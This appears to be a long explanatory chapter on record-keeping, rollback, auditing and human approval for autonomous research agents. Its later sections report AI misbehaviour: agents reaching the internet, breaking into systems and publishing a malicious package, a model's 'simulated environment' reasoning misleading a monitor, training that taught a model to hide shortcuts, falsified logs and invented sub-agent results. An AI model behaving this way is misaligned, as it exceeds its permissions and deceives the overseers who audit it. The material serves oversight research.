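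Re-running result 7 wouldn't help either, because its program leaves out severe failure. The agent has to reconsider that choice. A useful record therefore shows whether an earlier result was used to compute a later one or to make a choice, so the agent can tell whether to re-run a program or reconsider a decision.

The harness could list every note in the prompt as a parent of whatever the agent produces next. This would record the missing link, but after compaction the prompt contains a summary of all the earlier work, so one correction would mark every later result as suspect. The condensed log in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research* would have this effect, since it draws on hundreds of entries. If each sentence in the summary listed the identifiers of the results behind it, the software could mark only the sentences that a correction affects, though it would still have to find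 out which of them the agent had used.

*From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs* (2026) proposes building these records into the software that runs the agent. Most provenance systems collect a history for people to query later, but this software uses the recorded dependencies to help determine what to replay or invalidate as the agent works. *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (2026) notes that selective repair is easier with structured data, such as databases, because intermediate states are often explicit. With other kinds of evidence, the agent has to work out which of its sources and reasoning still hold.

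### How well selective repair works

Repairing an agent's notes requires a looser version of the algorithm, because a conclusion may rest on several pieces of evidence and repeating a step often means paying for another model call. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested such a version on 150 constructed cases in shopping, travel and customer support. In each case, at least one faulty memory had led an agent to a wrong answer.

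The method starts from the memories known to be faulty and follows recorded links through the agent's claims, plans, tool calls and later memories. A step is suspect only if these links connect it to a faulty memory, not merely because it came later. A suspect claim is kept if it also cites at least one unaffected source. The software deletes the faulty memories and can quarantine others derived from them, so that they remain available for inspection but the agent can't retrieve them. The agent then repeats only the affected steps that could influence its final answer, in their original order.

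To see whether each repair lasted, Wang and colleagues gave the agent the same request again in a new session with the repaired memory.

| Repair | Correct new answer | Failed again, among repaired cases | Sound memories kept | Average model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 0% | 4.0 |
| Delete every memory the agent had retrieved | 34.0% | 43.1% | 78.9% | 4.1 |
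| Let a language model decide what to repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 100% | 9.8 |
| Follow dependencies, repeat selected steps | 85.3% | 26.6% | 100% | 5.7 |
| Follow dependencies, repeat nearly every kind of step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 100% | 24.0 |

Clearing the memory failed in most cases, partly because it also destroyed sound information. Following dependencies produced the most correct answers, but more than a quarter of those repairs didn't last. Repairs failed most often with outdated records that had survived a failed update or deletion, where 78.1% of the repaired cases failed again. Repeating many more steps made repairs much more likely to last, but took four times as many model calls. A correct answer right after a repair is therefore weak evidence that the memory is clean.

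The experiment barely tested quarantine. Of 143 memories derived from faulty ones, 141 stayed because they had other support, and the software quarantined none. The test for support is also lenient. A travel plan that sets both a destination and a budget can stay because of one sound source, even if that source supports only the destination.

Wang and colleagues told every method which memories were faulty, and all the cases came with a complete record of the links. Neither is likely in practice. The best automatic method that Deng and colleagues tested missed the faulty step in more than half of real failures. The main results also come from a single run with GPT-4o, an old model.

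### What researchers have studied in 435 works

Few researchers have worked on repair at all. Ding and colleagues, whose June 2026 survey of always-on agents covers 435 works, ask six questions about anything an agent stores. Three of them, discussed earlier, concern how the agent may use the item: its authority, its scope and its actionability, meaning what kind of item it is. The other three bear on repair:

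- Mutability: can the agent revise it, replace it or let it expire?
- Provenance: what source and what processing produced it?
- Recoverability: can people reverse the decisions and later records that came from it?

The survey also sets out five invariants, rules that should hold however the agent processes its memory.

| Invariant | What it requires | A violation in the kidney study |
|---|---|---|
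| Authority monotonicity | A record can influence an action only while a current permission covers it, and permissions never widen silently | The agent uses patients' names after the hospitals end its access |
| Scope non-expansion | Processing a record never widens where the agent may use it | A rule for one hospital's laboratory becomes a rule for all four |
| Deletion propagation | Deleting a record also removes its summaries and other copies | A withdrawn average survives in the agent's notes |
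| Provenance preservation | A summary keeps enough of its origins for people to check and correct it | "Severe kidney failure is rare" has no link to the table behind it |
| Rollback traceability | Every action keeps a link to the records that justified it | Nobody can tell why the agent left out severe kidney failure |

Ding and colleagues recorded which operations each work covered. They found that 269 works covered retrieving stored information and 200 covered writing it, but only 88 covered auditing, 66 deleting and 27 rollback. No work from before 2025 offered any form of rollback, and only 9.5% of those from 2026 did.

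The count of 27 for rollback may be too high, because it combines reverting a stored fact, reversing a half-finished task and undoing an effect on the outside world, which is the hardest and rarest of the three. Ding and colleagues also found no work that reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required. Two months later, Wang and colleagues measured both. The counts depend on the survey's search and classification methods, but a few disputed classifications could not explain a tenfold gap between retrieval and rollback.

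A small experiment in the survey suggests that better search won't make up for missing records. It tested seven memory systems on nine kinds of problem, such as a cancelled permission or a deletion request, and checked whether they met 15 duties. Three systems that stored raw text met the same seven duties, although each searched its memory differently. They had no fields for the current permission or for actions that might need reversing. Two systems that reduced events to short facts met only three and four duties. A reference program that kept the required fields met all 15, but it was written for the survey to follow the survey's own rules. The experiment also used only one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to read the memories.

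### When a checked finding turns out to be wrong

Unlike many agents, DeepScientist, one of the systems in the ScientistOne audit, requires a finding to pass further, more demanding validation before it can influence which experiments run next. It keeps its findings in tiers during research campaigns that can last a month, and a finding that passes this validation moves up a tier. In terms of the status field, the finding changes from provisional to checked.

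Promotion makes a false finding less likely to be accepted but more damaging if it is. Ding and colleagues point out that one false finding could guide dozens of later experiments, and that DeepScientist's developers have not shown that withdrawing it would correctly update everything it influenced.

The dependency algorithm covers only part of this problem. An experiment that DeepScientist chose because of a false finding may still be sound, in which case its result can stay. The plan still needs correcting, including any promising direction that the system dropped because the false finding made it look hopeless. Re-running past experiments won't recover such a direction, because the system never tried it.

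### How DiscoveryAgent recovered from a leak

Queen and colleagues had to repair a real run of their research agent, DiscoveryAgent, and their records made this possible. DiscoveryAgent works in rounds, each testing one hypothesis. In each round, a lead agent called the director sends queries one at a time to other agents that run code or search the web. The protein study usually limited each round to ten queries.

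After every query, the software saves a readable version of the query and its result, along with a checkpoint containing the agents' conversations, the intermediate results, the report so far and the run's settings. A separate code repository stores the programs, data and figures, and each commit message gives the round and query that produced the change. When a round ends, the software merges its report into a long-term memory written in ordinary prose and keeps copies from before and after the merge.

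A code repository restores only files, so it is important to save the agent's conversations and memory along with the code. Ding and colleagues observe that coding agents already use version control, which can reverse a commit, but that the agents' memories aren't tied to it. Someone can therefore remove a bad program but leave a recommendation to use it in the agent's notes.

The fault arose in a protein task run where DiscoveryAgent chose its own hypotheses. An audit agent, a separate model that examines the saved records, traced some stored predictions the run was using to the forbidden download of held-back test data. It also identified the round in which the download happened.

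Queen and colleagues restored the checkpoint from the end of round 5 and resumed at round 6. They blocked the benchmark's known web addresses and isolated the system's files more strongly. The sandbox now checks file operations and common shell commands before they run, and ends a session if it detects a change outside the working folder. These controls are part of the software around the agent and are meant to reduce accidental access, so they may not stop an agent that looks for a way around them.

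The team then used audit agents to check the later rounds and the final model, and found no further access to the test data. The model from the repaired run ranked third among 113 methods on the held-back measurements.

Restoring the whole state also discarded any sound work done after round 5. *REVISE* is designed to avoid such losses by keeping finished steps that it can prove are still valid, even if they lie between invalid ones. But test data can influence a choice of method without leaving any link in the records, and the prose memory that the director reads at the start of each round could carry that influence forward. Returning to an earlier state removes both recorded and unrecorded influences, provided the fault began after the checkpoint. Selective repair makes more sense in the kidney study, where an early program caused the fault and later work may be sound.

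### Effects that no rollback can reach

A checkpoint restores only what the agent's software controls. Restoring Mythos 5's files would not have removed its malicious package from the outside systems that had installed it. For some actions, developers can prepare a compensating action in advance. *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* describes SagaLLM, which divides long tasks into steps and pairs them with recovery actions. Cancelling an order can serve as a compensating action, but if a doctor has already changed a patient's treatment because of the kidney report, all anyone can do is tell the doctor that the report was wrong.

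Restoring an earlier checkpoint can cause new harm. If an agent pays for a dataset and someone then restores a checkpoint from before the payment, the agent may pay again. It may also reuse a permission that was valid only once. Ding and colleagues cite work that prevents this by recording irreversible actions and replaying the recorded outcome instead of sending the request again, which requires that the rollback not erase the record.

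Copies also make mistakes hard to undo, because a withdrawn result may remain in summaries, search indexes and saved prompts. One benchmark in the survey tests whether a change reaches the entries that depend on it, and current systems scored 3%. Some copies also omit the source of a claim. The survey cites a 2026 study by Kwon in which a memory that kept an outdated conclusion without its source became impossible to correct and performed worse than an empty one.

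Permanent records can also conflict with requirements to delete data. If a patient withdraws from the kidney study, the hospitals may have to erase that patient's data, including from old checkpoints. A log that nobody can alter is excellent evidence of what the agent did, but if it contains the patient's data, the hospitals can't erase that data from it.

Full records also take up space. If the kidney agent's folder holds 20 gigabytes and the software copies all of it after each of 200 steps, the copies fill 4 terabytes. If each step changes 2% of the folder and the software saves only the changed files, the total is about 100 gigabytes. Queen and colleagues say they didn't test DiscoveryAgent's components separately because it is expensive to run, so the cost and benefit of its checkpoints alone are unknown.

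A project can save space by keeping every record but deleting outputs that are quick to recompute. In the kidney study, the software could delete the percentage changes in result 2, which take a minute to recompute, and keep the model in result 4, which takes five hours. It should still keep the fingerprint of result 2. Without it, the software couldn't tell during a later repair that the output was unchanged, and would have to run the model again.

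## How people audit a long agent run

Fingerprints and checkpoints are useful only if someone examines them, and nobody has time to examine everything. A Kosmos run involves tens of millions of tokens, and a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 500 hours to read ten million.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes one such audit. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated how agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. They left much of the analysis to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable", and used about $400,000 worth of model credits.

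An audit compares an agent's research claims with the record of how it produced them. The auditor must be a person or system other than that agent. Since no auditor can read everything, the outcome depends on what the auditor can access and how easily they can find the relevant part.

### Paper, research record and transcript

An auditor can examine the final paper, the research record or the transcript. The research record is the code, data, intermediate results, notes and checkpoints that the agent and its software saved. The transcript is the full log of the run, including the agent's written reasoning, its tool calls and their outputs.

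| Object of the audit | What it can reveal | What an auditor could find in the invented kidney study |
|---|---|---|
| Final paper | Contradictions, implausible numbers, conclusions that go beyond the reported results | Nothing obviously wrong, because the thirty analyses agree |
| Research record | Code that differs from the paper, unreported experiments, results that share a faulty file | A line in the cleaning program that drops patients without a second blood test |
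| Transcript | What the agent saw, tried and considered before it saved a result | The agent's remark that some of those patients may have died |

In the kidney study, the clearest warning is one sentence in a transcript of hundreds of steps. The cleaning program is much shorter, but the auditor has to realise why the relevant line matters. Some systems don't clearly separate transcripts from other records. DiscoveryAgent's research record, for example, includes its agents' conversations.

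### Finding faults with and without the logs

Luo and colleagues measured how much better an auditor detects faults when it sees a project's logs and code as well as its paper. They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the auditor and tested it on four faults: choosing unsuitable datasets, training on the test data, misusing measures of accuracy, and selecting experiments by their test scores. For each fault, they prepared 200 projects by Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, half of which had the fault. The auditor received a task description, rules for recognising the fault, and either the paper alone or the paper with its logs and code.

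| Fault | Correct verdicts, paper alone | Correct verdicts, with logs and code | Sound projects wrongly flagged, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% | 42% |
| Training on test data | 45.5% | 80.0% | 22% |
| Misused measures | 49.0% | 73.5% | 29% |
| Selection by test scores | 53.5% | 70.0% | 27% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 30% |

With only the papers, the auditor did about as well as guessing, which would be right 50% of the time. Access to the logs and code helped the auditor most in detecting training on test data, since the code shows which data a program loads.

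Even with full access, the auditor wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. These false flags matter more outside the experiment, where faults may be less common. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 projects and 100 have one of these faults. At the overall rates, the auditor would flag 78 of the faulty projects and 270 of the 900 sound ones, so only about 22% of its flags would be right.

Luo and colleagues inserted some of the faults into existing projects themselves, because the two research systems rarely or never trained on test data or misused measures. For training on test data, they changed the code and edited the logs to match. A fault that an agent commits by itself may be harder to see. The auditor also knew which fault to look for, which a reviewer of a real paper wouldn't. On the other hand, Gemini 2.5 Flash is an old and fairly small model, and a current one would probably do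 better. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require the logs and code with every AI-generated paper.

### Altered claims in DiscoveryAgent's reports

Queen and colleagues ran a similar test with newer models. They took 50 claims from DiscoveryAgent's report on classifying variable stars and altered 25 of them, for example by inflating a result, removing a caveat or describing a validation step that never happened. They repeated this with five different selections of claims. The auditor, GPT-5.6 Sol, labelled each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain.

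They scored the auditor with a measure called F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision, *P*, is the share of flagged claims that really are wrong, and recall, *R*, is the share of wrong claims that the auditor flags. Then

F1 = 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*)

An auditor that flags 24 of the 25 altered claims and one sound claim has 96% precision and 96% recall, so its F1 is 0.96. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so an auditor can't get a high score by flagging only the one or two claims it is surest about.

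With DiscoveryAgent's structured record, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.965. With only the report, it scored 0.268, about what an auditor would get by flagging four of the altered claims and none of the unaltered ones. Flagging all 50 claims would score 0.67, but GPT-5.6 Sol's lower score doesn't mean it did worse than chance, because only the label "misrepresented" counted as a detection, and "uncertain" is a reasonable answer when the evidence is missing.

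### Why auditors missed scattered evidence

Queen and colleagues gave the same auditor altered reports from Kosmos and from a general coding agent, along with the records of those runs. The auditor scored lower on both. The Kosmos record was 50 bundles of notebooks, memory files and outputs, while the coding agent's was a single folder of logs, code, data and figures.

The evidence needed to catch an altered claim was usually available but hard to find. One altered claim in the Kosmos report raised the share of stars with measurements in a certain colour band from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six audits caught it, because the dataset summary referred to another file for the true figure. Another alteration lowered the classifier's rate of confusing two rare types of star from 43% to 34%. Only five of nine audits caught it, because the correct number was in a notebook's printed output rather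 than the main results table.

Missing caveats can be harder to detect than changed numbers. Queen and colleagues removed the coding agent's warning that it had used the same validation data to choose its model and to evaluate it, and all three audits missed the omission. An auditor can catch a changed number with a single comparison to the right file, but noticing this omission required connecting separate experiments.

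The three reports made different claims, so some alterations may have been easier to find than others. Queen and colleagues had other models rate how hard each alteration was to find, without telling them which system it came from, and DiscoveryAgent's record still gave better results after they adjusted for difficulty. But the comparison covers only one research task, and the team that designed the test also built DiscoveryAgent.

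### Eight reviewers with an hour each

An audit agent can also help a person review a paper. Queen and colleagues tested this with a paper based on the first five rounds of a DiscoveryAgent run on proteins. Language models proposed 75 errors to insert. The researchers discarded duplicates, the easiest errors, and those nobody could reasonably find in the time allowed, which left 36.

Eight machine-learning researchers, randomly split into two groups of four, then had an hour to review the altered paper. One group received the paper and the code and could search them by keyword but not use AI tools. The other group also received the checkpoints and an audit agent that could answer questions about everything in them.

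| | Paper and code only | With checkpoints and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 21 | 33 |
| Reports that matched a planted error | 1 (4.8%) | 14 (42.4%) |
| Different planted errors found, average per person | 0.25 | 3.5 |

The reviewers who used the audit agent did far better, but on average, each still found fewer than a tenth of the 36 planted errors. Some of the reports that matched no planted error may describe real faults. The reviewers also had to check the agent's claims. It told one reviewer that the paper contained a statistical inconsistency, then withdrew the claim when the reviewer pointed to a figure that supported the paper.

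With only eight people, one unusually good or bad reviewer could change the averages a great deal. Even if all four reviewers with the audit agent outperformed all four without it, a two-sided permutation test would give a p-value of 2/70, or about 0.029, because there are 70 ways to divide eight people into two groups of four. Treating the 54 reported problems as independent would make the evidence look stronger than it is, since each person reported several.

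Besides the audit agent, the groups differed in whether they had the checkpoints and whether they could use any AI. The experiment therefore can't rule out that reviewers with an ordinary coding assistant and the same code would have done nearly as well.

### Errors that the paper and the record share

Every planted error in these two experiments made the report differ from the record. The error in the kidney study creates no such mismatch, so an auditor that only compares the report with the record would miss it.

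DiscoveryAgent made some errors of this harder kind in real projects. In a study of immune cells, it needed to identify paralogs, which are genes that arose when an ancestral gene was duplicated. It grouped genes by the first letters of their names, so it treated all genes beginning with "CD" as one family. Genes with similar names don't necessarily share an ancestor, and the mistake undermined that round's conclusion. An audit found the mistake only after the run.

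Finding such errors may require new analysis, so Queen and colleagues use two kinds of audit agents. Some can read and search the record but can't change it or rerun the research. Others can also run programs, but they write their results to a separate folder so that nobody confuses the audit with the original work.

An audit agent of the second kind helped qualify another finding from the immune-cell study. DiscoveryAgent had reported that genes central to the cell's regulatory network were more likely to be suitable drug targets. Its analysis had not accounted for how much information databases already held about each gene. When the team corrected for this, only the association with small-molecule drugs remained. The original code had done what DiscoveryAgent intended, but the choice of analysis was flawed.

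### Linking each claim to its evidence

A complete record is hard to audit if nothing connects a claim to the evidence behind it. Rasheed and colleagues argue that developers should aim for claim-level auditability, in which every important claim links to specific evidence and the link shows how that evidence bears on the claim. An ordinary log may show that an agent ran a program or opened a paper, but it doesn't show which sentence in the report depends on that step. Repeating the run won't recover the connection, because the model may make different choices the next time.

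They propose four measures of how well a report meets this aim:

- Provenance coverage: how many claims have a link to evidence.
- Provenance soundness: whether the evidence supports the claim.
- Contradiction transparency: whether the report discloses evidence against its claims.
- Audit effort: how much work it takes to verify them.

A report can do well on coverage and badly on every other measure. Rasheed and colleagues describe a project in which Sakana's AI Scientist tried to reduce the computing needed to train a model without losing accuracy. Accuracy rose, but so did the computing needed. The AI Scientist's paper still claimed improved efficiency, with the accuracy figures as its main evidence. Those figures were real and a reader could trace them, but they didn't support the claim.

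Citations to other papers can fail in the same way, because search tools often match text by subject. A search for evidence that a treatment works can therefore return a paper reporting that it doesn't.

### How many of Kosmos's statements were true

By design, every statement in a Kosmos report cites a notebook or a paper. Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports and asked scientists to judge them without seeing the cited code or papers. The scientists did their own analysis or literature search and marked each statement as supported or refuted. The test therefore checked whether the statements were true, but not whether the citations supported them.

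| Type of statement | Judged accurate |
|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 (85.5%) |
| Literature review | 23 of 28 (82.1%) |
| Synthesis, which interprets and combines findings | 11 of 19 (57.9%) |
| All | 81 of 102 (79.4%) |

The counts follow from the published percentages and the total of 102. Because there were only 19 synthesis statements, their true rate could plausibly be from about 36% to 77%. The scientists may also have refuted some statements because they chose a different but equally defensible analysis.

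One Kosmos run shows that a statement can be traceable and still claim more than the data support. Researchers gave Kosmos measurements of chemicals in the brains of mice, some of which were in a cold, protective state. Kosmos concluded that the cold brains were recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, and ruled out the possibility that they were making more from scratch. It based this on weak correlations between the nucleotides and their raw materials. But the data recorded only how much of each chemical was present at one moment, and Mitchener and colleagues point out that settling the question requires measurements over time. A reader who followed the citation would find only the correlations.

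An auditor with little time should probably check the synthesis statements first. These 19 statements contained eight of the 21 inaccurate ones, while checking 19 statements at random would find about four on average. Readers also tend to remember and act on synthesis statements.

Random checks are useful for estimating how accurate a report is, because they don't depend on the auditor's guess about where the errors are. But they are poor at finding a single serious mistake. If a report makes 100 claims and one is badly wrong, checking ten at random has a 10% chance of finding it.

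### Searching 481 million transcripts

Companies that run many agents have to decide which transcripts to examine. After learning that Claude models might have reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a batch from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the gap in August while collecting material for METR, and the missed batch contained a fourth incident.

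The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and the logs of sub-agents. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public network addresses. It selected 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%, for Claude to review. If people had spent ten minutes on each, the review would have taken more than 750 working years.

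The wider search found the four known incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. That is reassuring, but four incidents are too few to show how much the search would miss. If it missed 30% of such incidents, it would still have a 24% chance of finding all four. The filter also suits only one kind of problem: a search of this kind would probably discard the kidney study's transcript at the first stage, because the faulty cleaning program never contacts the internet.

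### When the agent's reasoning misleads the auditor

Anthropic also checked whether its monitors would have caught the original three incidents. One monitor uses Claude Opus 4.8 to review transcripts after the fact for sabotage and unusually reckless actions. It flagged only about 1% of the actions in the run in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to classify the actions as harmless. When Anthropic removed Mythos 5's written reasoning but kept the instructions, tool calls and outputs, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

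Removing the reasoning from what the monitor sees isn't always an improvement. In the incident involving an internal research model, the monitor raised the alarm largely because the model had recognised the harm and written about it in its reasoning. The tool calls and outputs alone didn't trigger an alarm. These results suggest running the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigating when either version raises an alarm, although this would also increase false alarms.

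An auditor can also question the agent, but its answers depend heavily on how the question is asked, so they are more useful as leads than as evidence. During replays of the attack on a real company, Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 whether it had permission to access the system, and it answered yes 75% of the time. When the researchers asked who had given permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model answered every time that the permission did not. Mythos 5 was more likely to acknowledge possible harm if the researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answer.

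### How training can make reasoning less informative

Written reasoning is most useful to an auditor if the model has no incentive to leave things out. If a developer penalises a model in training for writing about an improper shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty either by not taking the shortcut or by taking it without mentioning it.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) examines a small training run in which the training process could see and influence the model's reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, the rate at which the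 model mentioned shortcuts stayed about the same.

A monitor that read only the reasoning could have mistaken this for progress, because the model admitted fewer shortcuts while taking more. If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, in line with the 26% increase, it would have mentioned about 89 of them at the start and 80 at the end. Hidden shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46. The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

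Developers can create this incentive by accident. In spring 2026, Anthropic discovered that it had also trained on the model's reasoning in some training runs, which it tries hard to avoid. It traced the problem to several misconfigurations and has since added technical safeguards.

Agents may also tamper with the log. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, so operators need to keep logs where agents can't alter them.

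### Approving each step

A person can approve each command before the agent runs it, instead of auditing the run afterwards. This can prevent harm that a later audit couldn't undo, such as deleting the only copy of a dataset. But if an agent runs 500 commands and a person spends 30 seconds on each, approval takes more than four hours, and 30 seconds is too short to understand a long program.

Approval works better for dangerous actions than for silent errors. A command that deletes a folder or sends data to an unknown website may look suspicious before it runs. In the kidney study, the person would see a program that merges tables, converts units and drops incomplete entries, all normal steps. The effect on the results becomes clear only when someone compares the patients before and after cleaning, and by then the person has already approved the program.

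Claude Code has an automatic mode in which a classifier model judges each proposed action unless a rule already allows it. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent sees the reason and can try something else. After three blocks in a row, the software asks a person to decide.

Anthropic tested this classifier on the three incidents. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's, perhaps because that run looked like an ordinary security exercise, which the classifier had instructions to allow. At such a low rate, three blocks in a row would be unusual, so the software might never have asked a person. In a few replays, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company after a block, while Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again.

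People can also intervene less often but at more important moments. In DiscoveryAgent's steering mode, the agent works alone during each round, and a scientist then chooses, edits or replaces the next hypothesis. An economist using it to study home insurance corrected the agent between rounds because it kept trying to infer causes from data that could only describe trends. Approving individual commands would have been a poor way to catch this, because each calculation could be reasonable by itself.

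Queen and colleagues compared this mode with a fully autonomous run on the protein task. The steered version's predictions had a median correlation of 0.551 with the measurements, compared with 0.531 for the autonomous version, and were better on 134 of 217 sets of measurements. However, the steered version used a stronger model to write code in most rounds, so the scientist's guidance may not explain the whole difference.

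All these arrangements depend on people carefully reading what they approve. The limited evidence on this isn't encouraging. In the experiment with planted errors, the four reviewers without an audit agent found only one error between them.

Anthropic had a related problem with the tasks it uses to train its models. By spring 2026 it was producing new tasks faster than it could vet them. Automated monitors flagged tasks that seemed broken or easy to cheat, and a person then decided whether each flag was right. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic doesn't report how often this happened or how long reviewers spent on each flag. During a month-long freeze that began in April, the company flagged more than 10% of the tasks it was using and reinstated them only after repairs.

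Frequent false alarms may make this kind of mistake more likely. In the journal example, an editor who dismissed every flag without reading it would be right about 78% of the time and would let every faulty project through. Anthropic is now making it harder for reviewers to dismiss a flag and working with the people who build the tasks to reduce false alarms.

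## The arguments for and against unrestricted access

If people often approve an agent's steps without reading them, a laboratory could stop asking for approval and judge the agent by its results. The case for allowing this much freedom has four premises: open-ended research needs tools nobody can list in advance, each approval takes time and attention, a sealed sandbox contains any harm, and people can judge the results at the end.

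### The case for broad freedom

Long projects run into problems that nobody planned for. Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent six days to work on a machine-learning question, and during the run four rented computers kept crashing because a system folder was missing. The agent found and fixed the fault. If it had been limited to a list of approved commands, the list might well have left out something it needed for the repair.

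One objection is that a laboratory can restrict an agent without listing the commands it may run. It can let the agent run any program inside the sandbox and still decide which websites, datasets and accounts the program can reach. But it is hard to foresee which of these the agent will need, too. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. An agent that needs another public dataset overnight would have to wait until someone was available to grant access.

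Approvals also slow the work. Anthropic notes in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that a user can't start a large task and walk away if the software keeps asking for permission. People also stop paying attention to the requests. Users approve 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, but most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Stronger evidence comes from a test with 1,053 dangerous commands, relayed by the software site Hyrax. People blocked 13.6% of the commands, while Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89%. The share that people blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

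These figures are a good reason to stop asking people to approve every command, but not to stop checking altogether. The classifier is itself a check, and it is unreliable in unfamiliar conditions. It would have blocked only 7% of one model's actions in Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents. It also checks whether a command is dangerous, not whether an analysis is right. Defenders of broad freedom can reply that a person approving individual commands rarely judges the analysis either.

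The claim that a sealed sandbox contains the harm holds only if the sandbox is actually sealed. In Anthropic's incidents, the operators believed the network was closed when it was open. The claim also conflicts with the argument that agents need unforeseen tools, since a sandbox that lets an agent download any dataset, send email and rent computers isn't sealed. The best reply is to limit what the agent can lose or damage. A laboratory can test the sandbox before each run, issue accounts with small spending limits, and supply copies of the data instead of the originals. The worst likely outcome is then a wasted run if the data are public, but one open connection could still expose patients' records.

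Judging results at the end works well when a reliable test exists, such as a proof checker or measurements that the agent never saw. For most research, the final paper is a poor basis for judgement. Luo and colleagues' automated auditor did little better than guessing when it saw only the paper. A laboratory could also require the full record, but reading it can take a long time. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, AI as Normal Technology's essay on the study by Kirgis and colleagues, reports that the researchers spent over a hundred hours analysing the logs of a handful of runs. A verdict at the end also comes too late to redirect the work.

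### The case for granting access piece by piece

One argument for restricting access is that the longer an agent works alone, the more it can build on a faulty result before anyone notices. However, Lee and colleagues found no clear relationship between how long an agent worked and how well it did. Agents also catch some mistakes themselves. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which sub-agents invented or misreported results, and the lead agent corrected all five before the final draft.

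However, an early error can take more work to fix as a run gets longer, even if the average quality of long runs holds steady. In the invented kidney study, a scientist who checked on the first evening whether the number of deaths had changed during data cleaning would have had one table to repair, but by the third day there were thirty analyses to check.

Restriction also protects against operators misjudging what an agent can reach. But operators have to configure the restrictions too, and can get them wrong, as in Anthropic's incidents. If they grant access in small pieces, one mistake exposes less. For example, if someone accidentally leaves the network open, an agent with no passwords and only anonymous records can do less damage than one with a researcher's full account.

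A third reason to restrict access is that errors made during the research don't show in the final paper. This is mainly an argument for keeping good records, since an unrestricted agent with a complete log is easier to audit than a restricted agent without one. But some problems can't be undone after they are found in the log, such as a leak of held-back test answers.

Access can be granted piece by piece to memory as well as to files and networks. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) describes one person's system, shared by three agents, for job applications, language study and administrative deadlines. The agents may add log entries without asking, but they need the owner's explicit approval to change a rule, a reusable procedure or a check. This protects the material that governs future work and interrupts the owner only rarely.

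The arrangement has two gaps. First, the system had no automatic way to retire old rules, and its owner pruned them only once during the six-week study. Second, unrestricted additions can do harm. The kidney agent's note "use this file for all analyses" might count as an ordinary log entry, yet every later analysis followed it.

### What restriction costs

Anthropic reports that at business customers that adopted automatic approval, the people using it submitted about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase). Those customers may have differed from others to begin with, and more changes don't necessarily mean better software. Still, waiting for a person must slow the work somewhat.

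How much it matters depends on the rest of the project. AI as Normal Technology's essay refers to Amdahl's law, a formula from computing for the effect of speeding up one part of a job. If an agent does a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If an agent does half of a project's work 100 times faster than a person would, the whole project runs 1.98 times faster. Approvals that halve the agent's speed reduce this only to 1.96 times, because the other half of the work takes nearly all the time. If the agent does 99% of the work, the same slowdown cuts the overall speedup from about 50 times to about 34 times. Approvals therefore slow an automated search through thousands of programs much more than a study in which people spend weeks interpreting results.

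Software can also reduce the time agents spend waiting for people. *Build Your Personalized Research Group* (2025) presents freephdlabor, a system of several research agents in which a person can intervene without blocking the work. The agents keep their memory across sessions, so they can build on the person's feedback later. But agents that keep working may add results to a line of work that the person is about to stop.

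Strict rules can also lead people to avoid them. Claude Code has a setting called "dangerously-skip-permissions", which turns off every permission request. Anthropic says some developers use it to avoid the interruptions, which the company considers unsafe in most situations. A scientist might similarly move a project from a monitored server to a personal laptop, where nobody keeps a log. The laboratory would then have less oversight than under a looser rule that people followed. Its best response is to make the approved system convenient, for example by installing common tools in advance and answering requests quickly.

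Stopping people from approving requests without reading them is harder, because a stricter rule produces more requests and may make people read each one less carefully. A laboratory can instead ask for approval less often, and only for decisions that need a scientist's knowledge.

### Freedom within a bounded round

A middle position gives the agent broad freedom for a limited stretch of work, then has a scientist decide what happens next. *Agentic AI in Research*, guidance from Harvard's Kempner Institute, recommends giving an agent's loop a budget, a stopping criterion and review points. It suggests reserving fuller autonomy for well-defined, low-stakes tasks.

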